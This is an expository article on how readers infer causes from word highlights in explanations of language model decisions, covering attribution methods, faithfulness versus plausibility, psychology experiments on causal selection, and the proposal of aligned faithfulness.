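# How people read causes into highlighted words in AI explanations

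## What a highlight shows and three ways to read it

A highlight is a yes-or-no marking of words in a text, offered as an explanation of a language model's decision about that text. If a model labels a customer review negative, for example, a highlight might put "broke" and "refund" in yellow and leave the rest plain. Many papers call a highlight by an older name, "rationale". People want such explanations because language models compute their output from a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Someone who has to act on the output, such as a fact-checker, wants grounds for relying on it or setting it aside.

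A highlight shows only that certain words mattered. A reader can easily take it to mean that those words caused the decision, that they favoured it over some alternative, or that they were enough for it on their own. These are separate claims about the model, and one can be true while another is false.

### Where the markings come from

A heat map, which many authors call a "saliency map", is a graded highlight in which the strength of the colour shows each word's importance score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list of numbers, one for each word of the input. A highlight is then a list of zeros and ones, which a designer can produce by using the scores to choose which words to keep. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tried keeping either the k highest-scoring words,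 wherever they appear, or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total score.

Several families of methods produce the scores. The simplest deletes or masks a word and measures how much the model's output changes. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output would change if the numbers that represent the word inside the model changed slightly. A well-known variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up these slopes along a straight path from a blank reference input to the real one.

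Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The words are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the model's score when only the words in the set S are visible. Reveal the words one at a time, in some order, and note how much the score changes when word i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi})\right]$$

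Here π runs over the orders, and Pre is the set of words that come before word i in order π. An exact answer needs the model's score for every subset of the words, which is infeasible for more than about twenty words, so in practice software estimates the answer from a sample.

All of this is in everyday use. ELIA, the tool described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), lets users choose between gradients, Integrated Gradients and deletion, and shows the result as an interactive heat map. The choice affects the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

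A select-predict model instead uses the highlight to make its decision. One component, the selector, picks words from the input, and a second, the predictor, makes the decision from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design and tested it on beer reviews, where the model predicted the reviewer's ratings for qualities such as looks and smell. For a five-star rating on looks, the selector should pass on a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector learns which words to pick from the predictor's errors, without being shown the right words. Penalties for each word it selects and for each break between selected and unselected words lead it to choose short phrases.

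Training the two parts together was unstable, so Jain and colleagues separated them. An ordinary classifier supplies importance scores, an extractor turns the scores into excerpts, and a new classifier learns only from the excerpts. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still trains the two parts together, and penalises the selector when the share of words it selects differs from a target.

### Faithful and plausible

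An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for strictly separating the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

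The usual measurements assess one property or the other. Lei and colleagues checked their selector against reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic. For the beer's appearance, about 96 percent of the selected words were in sentences on that topic. This agreement with human labels is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't show how the model used the words.

Select-predict models rely on their construction for faithfulness. According to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the only input to the predictor. This guarantee concerns what the predictor received, but *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) goes further, describing the same restriction as a way to ensure that the selected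 words "were responsible for the classification". "Responsible" is a causal word, and whether the guarantee supports it depends on which kind of cause is meant.

### Causes and purposes

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution borrows two terms from the social sciences. Causal attribution means assigning a chain of causes to a decision, for example that the selector hid most of the text and the predictor then produced a label from the remainder. Social attribution means assigning purposes or beliefs to whoever or whatever made the decision or chose the marking. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" is an everyday social attribution. People also make such attributions to software. Someone who notices that a translation model always renders "doctor" as a man may conclude that the model believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

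Readers are likely to treat marked text the same way, because most of the marked text they see was marked by a person for a reason. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that readers may interpret a highlight according to who marked the text and why. Students mark passages that they expect to forget, that sum up the argument, or that surprise them or contradict something else. A reader who takes a model's highlight for a summary will infer that the marked words contained everything needed for the decision, while one who takes it for supporting evidence will infer only that they counted in the decision's favour. The assumed purpose thus determines which causal claim the reader infers. From this observation, Jacovi and Goldberg developed the idea of aligned faithfulness, which an explanation has when it is faithful and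 also works the way its readers assume it works.

### One headline, several correct highlights

To compare the possible causal claims, suppose a news classifier files headlines under Business, Sci/Tech or World. Each word has a fixed score for each topic, and the classifier picks the topic with the highest total. The headline is "Taiwan chip maker's shares jump on record profit", and words not in the table score zero.

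| Word | Business | Sci/Tech | World | Business minus Sci/Tech | Business minus World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| profit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| shares | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| chip | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The classifier outputs Business, which scores 8, while the other two classes score 3 each. We can see everything about how this classifier works, so any disagreement over the right highlight must come from the question being asked, not from ignorance of the model.

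The first question is what the decision depended on. A but-for cause is a word, or set of words, without which the decision would have been different. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) gives the example of a loan application that the bank would have accepted but for the low balance. No single word in the headline is a but-for cause, because Business still wins when any one word is deleted. The totals are 5, 3 and 3 without "profit" or without "shares", 7, 0 and 3 without "chip", and 7, 3 and 0 without "Taiwan". Of the six possible pairs, only "profit" and "shares" change the decision when deleted together. The totals are then 2, 3 and 3, so Business loses however the tie between the other two is broken. A highlight of the smallest but-for cause therefore marks "profit" and "shares".

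A sufficient reason is a set of words that yields the same decision when the other words are hidden. "Profit" alone scores 3, 0 and 0, so it is a sufficient reason for Business, and so is "shares". "Chip" alone leads to Sci/Tech and "Taiwan" alone to World. The shortest correct highlight is now one word long, and either "profit" or "shares" qualifies. The method in *What made you do this?* (2018) allows for this by searching for a collection of separate sufficient sets for a single input. Trained classifiers can also have several sufficient sets for one input. One that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for put "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?" under numbers. Several word groups contributed, including "denver" and "from denver", but *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) reports that only "far is" and "how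 far is" were sufficient.

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define sufficiency more strictly. They call a feature sufficient only if it guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. "Profit" meets this definition if we may only hide other words in this headline, but not if we may also write new ones, since a text with "profit" once and "chip" twice would score 5 for Business and 6 for Sci/Tech. Anyone who claims that certain words were enough therefore also needs to specify what may vary.

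The remaining reading compares outcomes. Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil, as in "why this rather than that?". Jacovi and Goldberg give the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This is a good answer if the foil is drinking nothing, but a poor one if the foil is drinking tea, which would also have quenched his thirst. A contrastive answer should cite what makes the difference between fact and foil. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, calls this the difference condition. Giving one complete explanation for the fact and another for the foil does not meet it.

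The last two columns of the table give the differences for the headline. For "Why Business rather than World?", the highlighted words are those that scored higher for Business than for World, which are "profit", "shares" and "chip". For "Why Business rather than Sci/Tech?", they are "profit", "shares" and "Taiwan". The word "chip" supports Business over World but counts against Business over Sci/Tech, although its scores have not changed. The term "contrastive reason" can mislead here. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses it for a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction, whatever the new outcome is, which is close to a but-for cause and names no foil.

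### Why better scores do not settle the matter

An accurate heat map is not enough to decide between these highlights. The toy classifier only adds, so deletion, gradients and Shapley values all give the same scores for Business: 3, 3, 1 and 1. Cutting the map to two words leaves "profit" and "shares", which happen to be the smallest but-for cause. But the cut came from a length limit, and a reader could just as well conclude that each word was enough on its own or, falsely, that both were needed.

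Shapley values can even be the same for opposite causal structures. If we apply the formula to the decision instead of the score, we count 1 when the visible words give Business and 0 when they do not. "Profit" makes a difference only when it arrives before "shares", which happens in half of all orders, so each of the two words gets ½ and the others get nothing. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Measured against a reference input of zeros, each feature again gets ½. Yet either word alone is enough to make the headline Business, whereas the product is 1 only when both features are present. A reader who saw only the two halves could not tell which situation produced them. If the reference input for the product already contains the first feature, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second. Sarpong and Commey count both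 results for the product as valid, because they come from different comparisons.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, object that calling a word important can mean either that it is necessary for the label or that it is sufficient, so they give each word two scores. To estimate how necessary a word is, they replace it, often along with some of its neighbours, and count how often the label changes. To estimate how sufficient it is, they keep the word, replace others and count how often the label stays the same. For a good hate-speech detector, "women" in "I hate women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless. A detector for which the word is sufficient is liable to flag innocent sentences about women. A single importance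 score would not distinguish this detector from a good one.

A feature can score high without being either necessary or sufficient for the output. Mothilal and Tan tested two popular scoring methods, LIME and SHAP, on income and credit data and found that the top-ranked features were often neither. These features were table columns, so the frequencies may differ for words in a text, but a word's high score still doesn't guarantee either property.

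When a model writes text, a highlight can answer more than one question, because each word the model produces becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A map of what helped to predict "noir" as the next word puts most of the colour on "Le chien est", which the model had just written. A map of which prompt word accounts for "noir" puts it on "black". Both maps use the same model, method and sentence. In a test on 120 questions from a public dataset, when the model's own earlier words could receive attribution, they received 29 percent of the total, compared with 25 percent for the user's question. Someone who read that map as showing the prompt's influence would underestimate that influence. Nguyen proposes stating with every map which output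 it explains, what it holds fixed and which words could receive colour.

Highlights seldom come with such a statement, so readers usually have to choose the meaning themselves. If only "profit" is highlighted, the highlight is correct when read as a sufficient reason for Business but wrong when read as a but-for cause, since the label would have been the same without the word. A select-predict model whose selector passed on only "profit" would be faithful in the accepted sense, but readers could still make this mistake. If the word were removed, the selector could pass on "shares" and the label would stay the same. Highlighting "profit", "shares" and "chip" is correct for a reader asking why the label was Business rather than World, but misleading for one asking why it wasn't Sci/Tech, because "chip" favored Sci/Tech over Business by two points.

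## Experiments on what people infer when someone names a cause

Everyday explanations leave out about as much as highlights do. Someone who says "The fire started because of a short circuit" names one event without specifying whether it was enough by itself, what else had to be in place, or what they are comparing the fire with. Listeners still infer much of this, often correctly. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how they do it, and research on highlights uses their results.

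### Why this rather than that

A why-question usually has a foil, the alternative to what happened, even when nobody states it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats a standard example from philosophy, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker who stresses "Adam" is asking why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, while a speaker who stresses "apple" is asking why he ate that rather than something else.

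Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that a foil, the alternative to what happened, can make a question easier to answer. Someone's taste for modern plays explains why they saw a modern play rather than a classic, even though it doesn't explain why they went out at all. *The Problem of Causal Selection* (Hesslow, 1988) uses comparison to explain why people name so few of an event's causes. If a condition was present in both of the cases being compared, it can't account for the difference between them. For example, oxygen was present on the hillsides that didn't burn in California's wildfires as well as on those that did. *Causal Explanation* (Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, 2017) mentions oxygen as a cause of those fires that would rarely count as an explanation of them.

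The psychologist Denis Hilton put more weight on the listener. His *Conversational Processes and Causal Explanation* (1990) treats explaining as part of conversation, in which "someone explains something to someone", so the usual rules of conversation apply, such as telling people what they need to know and skipping what they already know. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought this work to computer scientists. Two of its main conclusions are that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select a few causes out of many.

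### Purposes in moving shapes

People supply purposes as readily as they supply foils. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The researchers asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people, although the instruction had not mentioned people or intentions. The finding is about how viewers describe motion, since a student could write that the large triangle was angry without believing that triangles have feelings.

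The beliefs people attribute to a moving figure also depend on what those beliefs would explain. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. After each animation, people ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to make each one. If the player walks to box 1, it seems natural to say "The player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" but odd to say "The player believes that box 2 is empty", even if the second statement is almost certainly true.

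Ying and colleagues compared people's rankings with several formulas. Scoring each belief by how probable it was gave a correlation of 0.36 with the rankings. Scoring by how much a listener would learn from a statement gave 0.43, and combining the two gave 0.68. Scoring by whether the belief had caused the player's moves gave 0.81 by itself. The researchers tuned the formulas to these same rankings, so the correlations may be somewhat inflated, but the gap between the causal formula and the others is wide.

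### Which cause people name

*Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) divides explaining an event into two tasks, working out what happened and picking out the causes that contributed most. It calls the second task causal selection. For a long time, researchers thought that people who select a cause prefer an abnormal one, such as a cause that is rare, breaks a rule or involves something failing to work as intended. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* gives the example of two cars, one that went through a red light and one that went through a green light. People name the car that went through the red light as the cause.

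Much of the evidence came from written stories in which somebody did something wrong, so people's answers might have expressed blame instead of a judgement about causes. To avoid this, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, used balls instead of people. Balls A and B roll towards a third ball, E, and each must first get past a blocker. One blocker lets a ball through 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. In one version, E goes through a gate only if both balls hit it. In the other, one hit is enough. Participants watched ten clips to learn the odds, then saw a clip in which both balls got past their blockers and E went through the gate. They chose whether E went through because of ball A or ball B.

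When E needed both hits, people chose the ball that had been unlikely to get through, but when one hit was enough, they chose the likely one. The preference for abnormal causes therefore depends on the causal structure. It also isn't only a way of blaming people, because the causes here were balls.

One explanation is that people name the event that would be the best place to intervene. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) calculates this for each ball by taking the chance that E goes through the gate if someone makes sure the ball gets past its blocker, and subtracting the chance that E goes through if someone stops the ball.

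| Ball | E needs both hits | One hit is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A (20% chance of getting through) | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| B (80% chance of getting through) | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The unlikely ball makes the larger difference when E needs both hits, and the likely ball does when one is enough, which matches people's choices. The match depends on this measure. If people just looked for the event that would make the outcome most probable, they would have no reason to prefer either ball when one hit is enough, because either would guarantee the outcome. Other researchers trace the pattern to the alternatives that come to mind most easily, since a rare event makes people think of how things normally go. Accounts based on blame fit the pattern less well because, as Kirfel and colleagues point out, they don't explain why people name the person who followed the rules when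 one person's action was enough.

Speakers also adapt to their listeners. Harding and colleagues discuss an old example of a road death, which a physician attributes to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to defective brakes and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. On their reading, each speaker picks the part of the same causal story that matters to the decision their listeners face. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people explained events in which they had to infer some causes they could not see. They named these unseen causes more often than existing theories predicted, perhaps to share what they had worked out.

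### Reasoning back from the named cause

If speakers follow a regular pattern in choosing which cause to name, a listener who knows the pattern can use the named cause to infer other facts about the situation. Kirfel and colleagues imagine a flatmate, Suzy, who had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and who knew one subject well and the other badly. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, a listener would naturally conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, although she hasn't said so.

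Two experiments tested these inferences, using the balls and a story about an office with a motion detector. In the story, the boss tells one of two employees to stay away the next morning, but both come in and the detector goes off. In one version, two people are needed to set it off, and in the other, one person is enough. The abnormal cause here is the employee who disobeyed, rather than a rare event. The results were much the same for the balls and the office.

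For the first experiment, Kirfel and colleagues recruited 210 people and kept the 154 who passed checks on their understanding of the set-up. Each participant learned one causal structure and first chose their own explanation. When the outcome needed both causes, 89 percent named the abnormal one, compared with 32 percent when either cause was enough. Participants then saw a diagram that left out which cause was abnormal. They read that Ben, who had seen the whole scene, had explained it by naming one ball, and they had to say whether that ball had been the likely or the unlikely one.

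People answered on a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal). Their answers averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. Since 41 is fairly close to the midpoint, people inferred rather little from Ben's choice when either cause was enough. This fits the way people choose causes themselves, because they prefer the abnormal cause when both are needed more strongly than they prefer the normal cause when either is enough.

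The second experiment reversed the problem: the 143 people who remained out of 213 knew which cause was abnormal, but the diagram did not show whether the outcome had needed both causes. On a scale where 100 meant that the outcome certainly needed both, their answers averaged 74 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 when he named the normal one. People thus inferred whether a cause would have been enough alone from a sentence that only named it, and this is one of the things a highlight leaves open.

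Listeners seem to draw on their own habits of naming causes when they interpret someone else's explanation. In the second experiment, 80 people had named the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes and the normal cause when either was enough. Their average answers for the two kinds of explanation were 59 points apart, compared with 31 points for the 44 people who had named the abnormal cause both times.

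These listeners had a lot of help, because they chose between two possibilities and already knew one of the two relevant facts. The analysis also excluded about three in ten recruits for failing the checks. Kirfel and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew neither fact could conclude only that either the outcome needed both causes and the named one was abnormal, or one cause was enough and the named one was normal.

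### Learning an unknown system from explanations

Later experiments gave people less information at the start. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues (2023) asked 156 people to work out the connections in devices with three components, some of which could switch on others. One group saw which components lit up in each of ten rounds, a second read explanations such as "B activated because A activated", and a third got both. People initially got about 46 percent of the connections right, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. After ten rounds, those who had only observed got 44 percent right, those who had only read explanations got 71 percent, and those who had done both got 67 percent.

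People who had explanations gained nothing from also having observations, although an ideal reasoner would have. For 48 of the 53 people who had both, a model that ignored the observations described their answers better than one that used them. This may be partly because an explanation gives the direction of a connection, which lights alone don't. The instructions also guaranteed that the explanations were true, though not that they were the most informative available, and this guarantee may have encouraged people to rely on them.

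People also made inferences about connections that the explanation had not mentioned. When they read that B activated, but not because of C, they were more likely to infer that A activates B than that B activates A, whereas the ideal reasoner favored B activating A.

A true explanation can even do harm. In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) asked 298 people to work out the rule of a game. In each round, one ball was drawn from each of four urns, A, B, C and D. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 90, 60, 40 and 10 percent, respectively. A player won with a coloured ball from C, or with coloured balls from both A and D. Everyone saw ten rounds and then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws.

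One group saw only the draws and the results. The other two groups also saw a dotted box around some of the balls in each round, with a sentence saying the player had won or lost because of those balls. This is close to a highlight, with balls in place of words. For one of these groups, the boxes marked the causes people would naturally name, and for the other, they marked different causes that had also played a part.

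People who saw no boxes got 11.9 of the 16 predictions right on average. Those whose boxes marked the natural causes got 12.8, and those whose boxes marked the other causes got 11.0. This last group did worse than people who saw no boxes, even though its boxes were accurate. The differences are small, and people seldom worked out the whole rule even with the best explanations. Many settled on the simpler idea that only urn C mattered, which gives the right answer for 14 of the 16 draws.

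### A model of the listener

Harding and colleagues describe a listener's inference from a named cause as a three-stage calculation. They build on the rational speech act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.

The calculation starts with a literal listener, who assigns a probability to each situation that might be the actual one. When this listener hears "E because C", they rule out every situation in which C did not help to cause E, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose Bob asks Alice why she is tanned and she replies that she was just in Rome. She would be tanned if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had been to a tanning salon. Of the eight combinations of Rome, sun and salon, five would leave her tanned, but Rome is a cause of the tan in only two. It was sunny in both, so Bob learns that Rome was sunny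 even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

Next comes a speaker who knows the actual situation and wants to say whatever will be most useful to the literal listener. The probability that she chooses the statement m in situation w is

$$P_S(m\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,[\,U(m,w)-\mathrm{Cost}(m)\,]\big)$$

U is how well the listener is likely to do after hearing m, Cost is higher for long or obscure statements, and β is how reliably the speaker picks the best option. Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do. Harding and colleagues then assume that the listener will try to change the outcome by changing one factor, and they score the listener by how often this would work. This gives the same arithmetic as the table for the balls, so the speaker names the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes and the normal cause when either was enough.

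The last stage is a pragmatic listener, who considers how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words in each possible situation:

$$P_L(w\mid m)\;\propto\;\mathrm{Prior}(w)\,P_S(m\mid w)$$

This listener also draws conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob has also forgotten Charlie's birthday and wonders whether that is part of the reason. Alice has time to name only one cause, and she says Charlie is cross because Bob was late. Taken literally, her answer adds nothing, since Bob already knew that his lateness was at least part of the reason. But Bob can conclude that the forgotten birthday didn't matter, because if it had, Alice would have mentioned it so that he could apologise.

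Harding and colleagues derive the direction in which the listener's beliefs move, but not the amount. Kirfel and colleagues illustrate the amount with assumed numbers. The listener considers the two causal structures equally likely beforehand. Speakers name the abnormal cause with probability 0.8 if the outcome needed both causes and 0.3 if either was enough. When a speaker names the abnormal cause, Bayes' rule gives

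$$P(\text{both needed}\mid\text{abnormal cause named})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}\approx0.73$$

If the speaker names the normal cause instead, the relevant probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7, which gives 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Kirfel and colleagues report 0.27, which is 1 minus 0.73. But the two results don't have to add up to 1, because the speaker names a different cause in each case.

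The slip matters when we compare the model with people. In the second experiment, participants named the abnormal cause 87 percent of the time when the outcome needed both causes and 33 percent of the time when either was enough. From these frequencies, Bayes' rule gives a 0.73 probability that the outcome needed both causes if the abnormal one is named, and 0.16 if the normal one is named. The average answers were 74 and 27 out of 100, so the first is close to the calculated figure and the second is closer to 50 than the calculation predicts.

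The correction also affects the explanation of why people's own habits mattered. Kirfel and colleagues assume probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 for people who always named the abnormal cause, and calculate that these people should draw weaker conclusions than the others. With the arithmetic corrected, the assumed probabilities give both groups a gap of about 0.5 between the two kinds of explanation. The measured difference between the groups stands, but the model would need different assumptions to predict it.

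### When an algorithm chooses the words

The pragmatic listener's conclusions depend on how the speaker chooses which cause to name. Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who knows the whole causal situation and wants only to help, though they note that a later model could drop both assumptions. A highlighting algorithm may not choose words this way. Suppose it marks the abnormal cause half the time, whichever causal structure is true. The calculation then gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the marking is no evidence about the structure. A reader who takes it for a human speaker's choice would still raise the probability of one structure from 0.5 to 0.73.

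Unmarked words can mislead readers in the same way. In the headline about the Taiwanese chip maker, "shares" and "profit" had the same scores, and either was enough for the label Business. An algorithm allowed to mark only one word might break the tie by choosing the first, "shares". Someone who reasons as Bob did about the birthday would then conclude that "profit" didn't matter.

People can shorten their explanations because listeners can fill in what is left out. Lei and colleagues also trained their selector to keep its selections short, but the training did not account for what the reader knows. People also like to name causes that their listeners can't see, but a highlight can mark only words already in front of the reader.

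The chooser doesn't have to be human. Navarre and colleagues used two mathematical models of causal selection to decide where to put the helpful boxes, so an algorithm can imitate human choices well enough for people to learn from them. An algorithm may not even have to imitate human choices. Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could learn just as much from speakers with exactly the opposite preferences, as long as the listeners shared those preferences. Readers could in principle learn how an algorithm chooses too, but somebody would have to tell them. The people who did worst in the urn game saw true explanations in the same format as everyone else's, with no indication that the boxes left out the causes a person would have named.

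## The proposal that a faithful highlight must match its reader's causal reading

In the urn game, accurate boxes left one group worse off than people who saw no boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same kind of failure in explanations of language models. They argue for aligned faithfulness because a true account of how a model works can still misinform readers who assume it works differently.

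One of their examples is the neural module network, a model that answers a question by making a plan of named building blocks and then running the data through them. The plan shows exactly which blocks ran and in what order, but Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues argued in 2020 that such plans could be unfaithful because some blocks did not do what their names suggested. If a block named "count" does something other than counting, a reader of the plan will misunderstand the model.

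### From a true chain to a false belief

The first of the argument's three premises is that an explanation conveys a causal chain to a person. For example, a selector hides most of the words and a predictor decides from the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg tied faithfulness to the model's "true reasoning process" in their earlier paper, which leaves open what counts as reasoning. They call a method faithful in the paper on social attribution if it accurately describes causal information about how the decision came about.

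The second premise is that readers attribute purposes to the chain. Jacovi and Goldberg assume that readers always do this, which goes further than evidence such as Heider and Simmel's experiment with moving shapes. But the argument works for any reader who attributes a purpose, even if some readers don't.

The third premise links purposes to mechanisms. Someone who thinks a selector summarises the text will expect it to have kept whatever the decision required. If the selector did something else, the reader will have a false belief about what happened in the chain, even though their description of the chain is true.

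Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful method human-aligned if the model and the method "adhere to the social attribution of intent by human observers", meaning that the model behaves as its readers assume. The quality of an explanation therefore depends partly on its audience, and the same highlight could be aligned for some readers but not others.

The definition also changes the order of a designer's work. Designers control the causal chain but not the purposes readers see in it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that designers should start with the behaviour people expect, then restrict what the model may do at each step until it behaves that way.

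### Eight claims about the marked words

Jacovi and Goldberg apply this to highlights by listing eight claims a reader might infer from one. They group six of these claims into two kinds of behaviour, summarising and giving evidence.

| | Claim | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The marked words support the decision | | yes |
| 2 | The model chose them after deciding | | yes |
| 3 | They are enough for making the decision | yes | yes |
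| 4 | The model chose them without regard to the decision | yes | |
| 5 | The model chose them before deciding | yes | |
| 6 | They include all the information behind the decision | yes | |
| 7 | The pattern of marks is enough for the predictor, whatever the words are | | |
| 8 | They explain nothing | | |

A summary shortens the text for a decision not yet made, so it has to be complete and can't favour one answer. Evidence supports a decision that already exists, so it can leave a great deal out, like the passages a lawyer quotes to support a conclusion reached after reading the whole file. Jacovi and Goldberg think readers are unlikely to expect the failures described in claims 7 and 8.

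No highlight can satisfy all of the first six claims, because claims 2 and 5 contradict each other. A designer has to choose between the two behaviours. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the designers of select-predict models never made this choice, so these models guarantee none of the six.

If such a model works as intended, it picks words before it decides, which rules out claim 2. Jacovi and Goldberg say this also rules out claim 1. Strictly, it doesn't, because words picked in advance can still support the decision, but nothing ensures that they do. If the selector passed "profit" and "chip" from the headline about the Taiwanese chip maker to the predictor, the predictor would choose Business by 4 points to 3, although "chip" favours Sci/Tech.

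Claims 3 to 6 depend on the selector leaving the decision to the predictor, but training doesn't ensure that it does. The selector learns from whether the final label was right, so it can pick a label itself and then pass on words that lead the predictor to the same label. In that case, it chose the words after a decision and because of it, contrary to claims 4 and 5. The words that led to its decision may also not be among those it highlighted, contrary to claim 6.

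Claim 3 is less clear-cut. The predictor receives only the marked words, so they are always enough for it. But they may not be enough for the model as a whole, because the selector might have chosen a different label if given those words alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a selector could produce true summaries if it had no access to the task, but they knew of no such model. Training the two parts separately, as Jain and colleagues did, does not remove the problem, because the scores that guide their extractor come from a classifier trained on the same task.

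### Understanding a decision without being persuaded by it

Alignment is about whether people understand from an explanation how the model arrived at its output, while plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg use the word, is about whether the explanation convinces them that the output is right. The two may be easy to confuse because both depend on the reader.

A highlight that marks only the commas and full stops in a film review is aligned if the classifier relied on punctuation and the reader understands the highlight that way. Hardly anyone would find it convincing, but a user can learn from it not to trust the label, and a developer can see what to fix. A highlight that marks "profit" in the business headline looks much more sensible, but it misleads anyone who concludes that the label would change without the word.

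Training a model to match human highlights would make its highlights more plausible, but could hide the kind of fault that the punctuation highlight reveals. Jacovi and Goldberg reject persuasion as a design goal, though some others in the field do not. In their view, the giver of an explanation may want to persuade, but the recipient wants to understand the decision and can then judge whether the steps were reasonable.

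They also distinguish alignment from success in forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. They expect aligned explanations to help people make these predictions. But people might correctly predict the labels of a select-predict model without noticing that the selector had already made the decision.

### What one marked word leaves open

A later paper that Goldberg also co-wrote, *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022), replaces the list of claims with a general scheme. It starts from the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on folk concepts, the everyday categories people use to explain what others do. The paper illustrates these concepts with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drove at 50. It then hit a bump it couldn't detect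 and left the road.

They compare this full story with a highlight on the word "Mexican" in a restaurant review, "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a classifier has labelled positive.

| Part of the story | The crash | The review |
|---|---|---|
| Representation cause: something that changed how the system represented the situation | The sign, the camera and the debris | The word "Mexican" |
| Internal representation: what the system took the situation to be | A 50 km/h limit, and a rule to stay within the limit | Not given |
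| External cause: something that changed the outcome but not the representation | The bump | None |
| Contrast case: the alternative that shows what a cause did | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly | Not given |

The highlight marks "Mexican" but leaves the reader to work out the foil and which change to the word would matter. The foil is clear, since the only alternative to positive is negative, but readers may differ on the change. One may suppose that the classifier treats "Mexican" as the name of a country's cuisine, and wonder how it would classify "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another may suppose that it treats the word as a kind of food, and think of "Best fish I've ever had!" instead.

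Other methods leave out different information. Some detect which concepts a model uses, and might report that it classified a picture of a cat as a carnivore because it recognised whiskers. They don't report what in the picture the model identified as whiskers, which may have been long blades of grass.

Jacovi and colleagues predict that readers will fill such blanks with guesses, though their examples use imagined readers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study of real readers that supports the prediction. Participants saw how much each fact about an applicant had contributed to an AI's output, and they often understood the ranking and direction of the contributions correctly. They also wanted to know what would happen if one of the values rose. Knowing that the current value had lowered the score didn't tell them, so they made up assumptions about how the explanation worked and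 used them to work out an answer. They also assumed that patterns they had seen for one applicant held for others.

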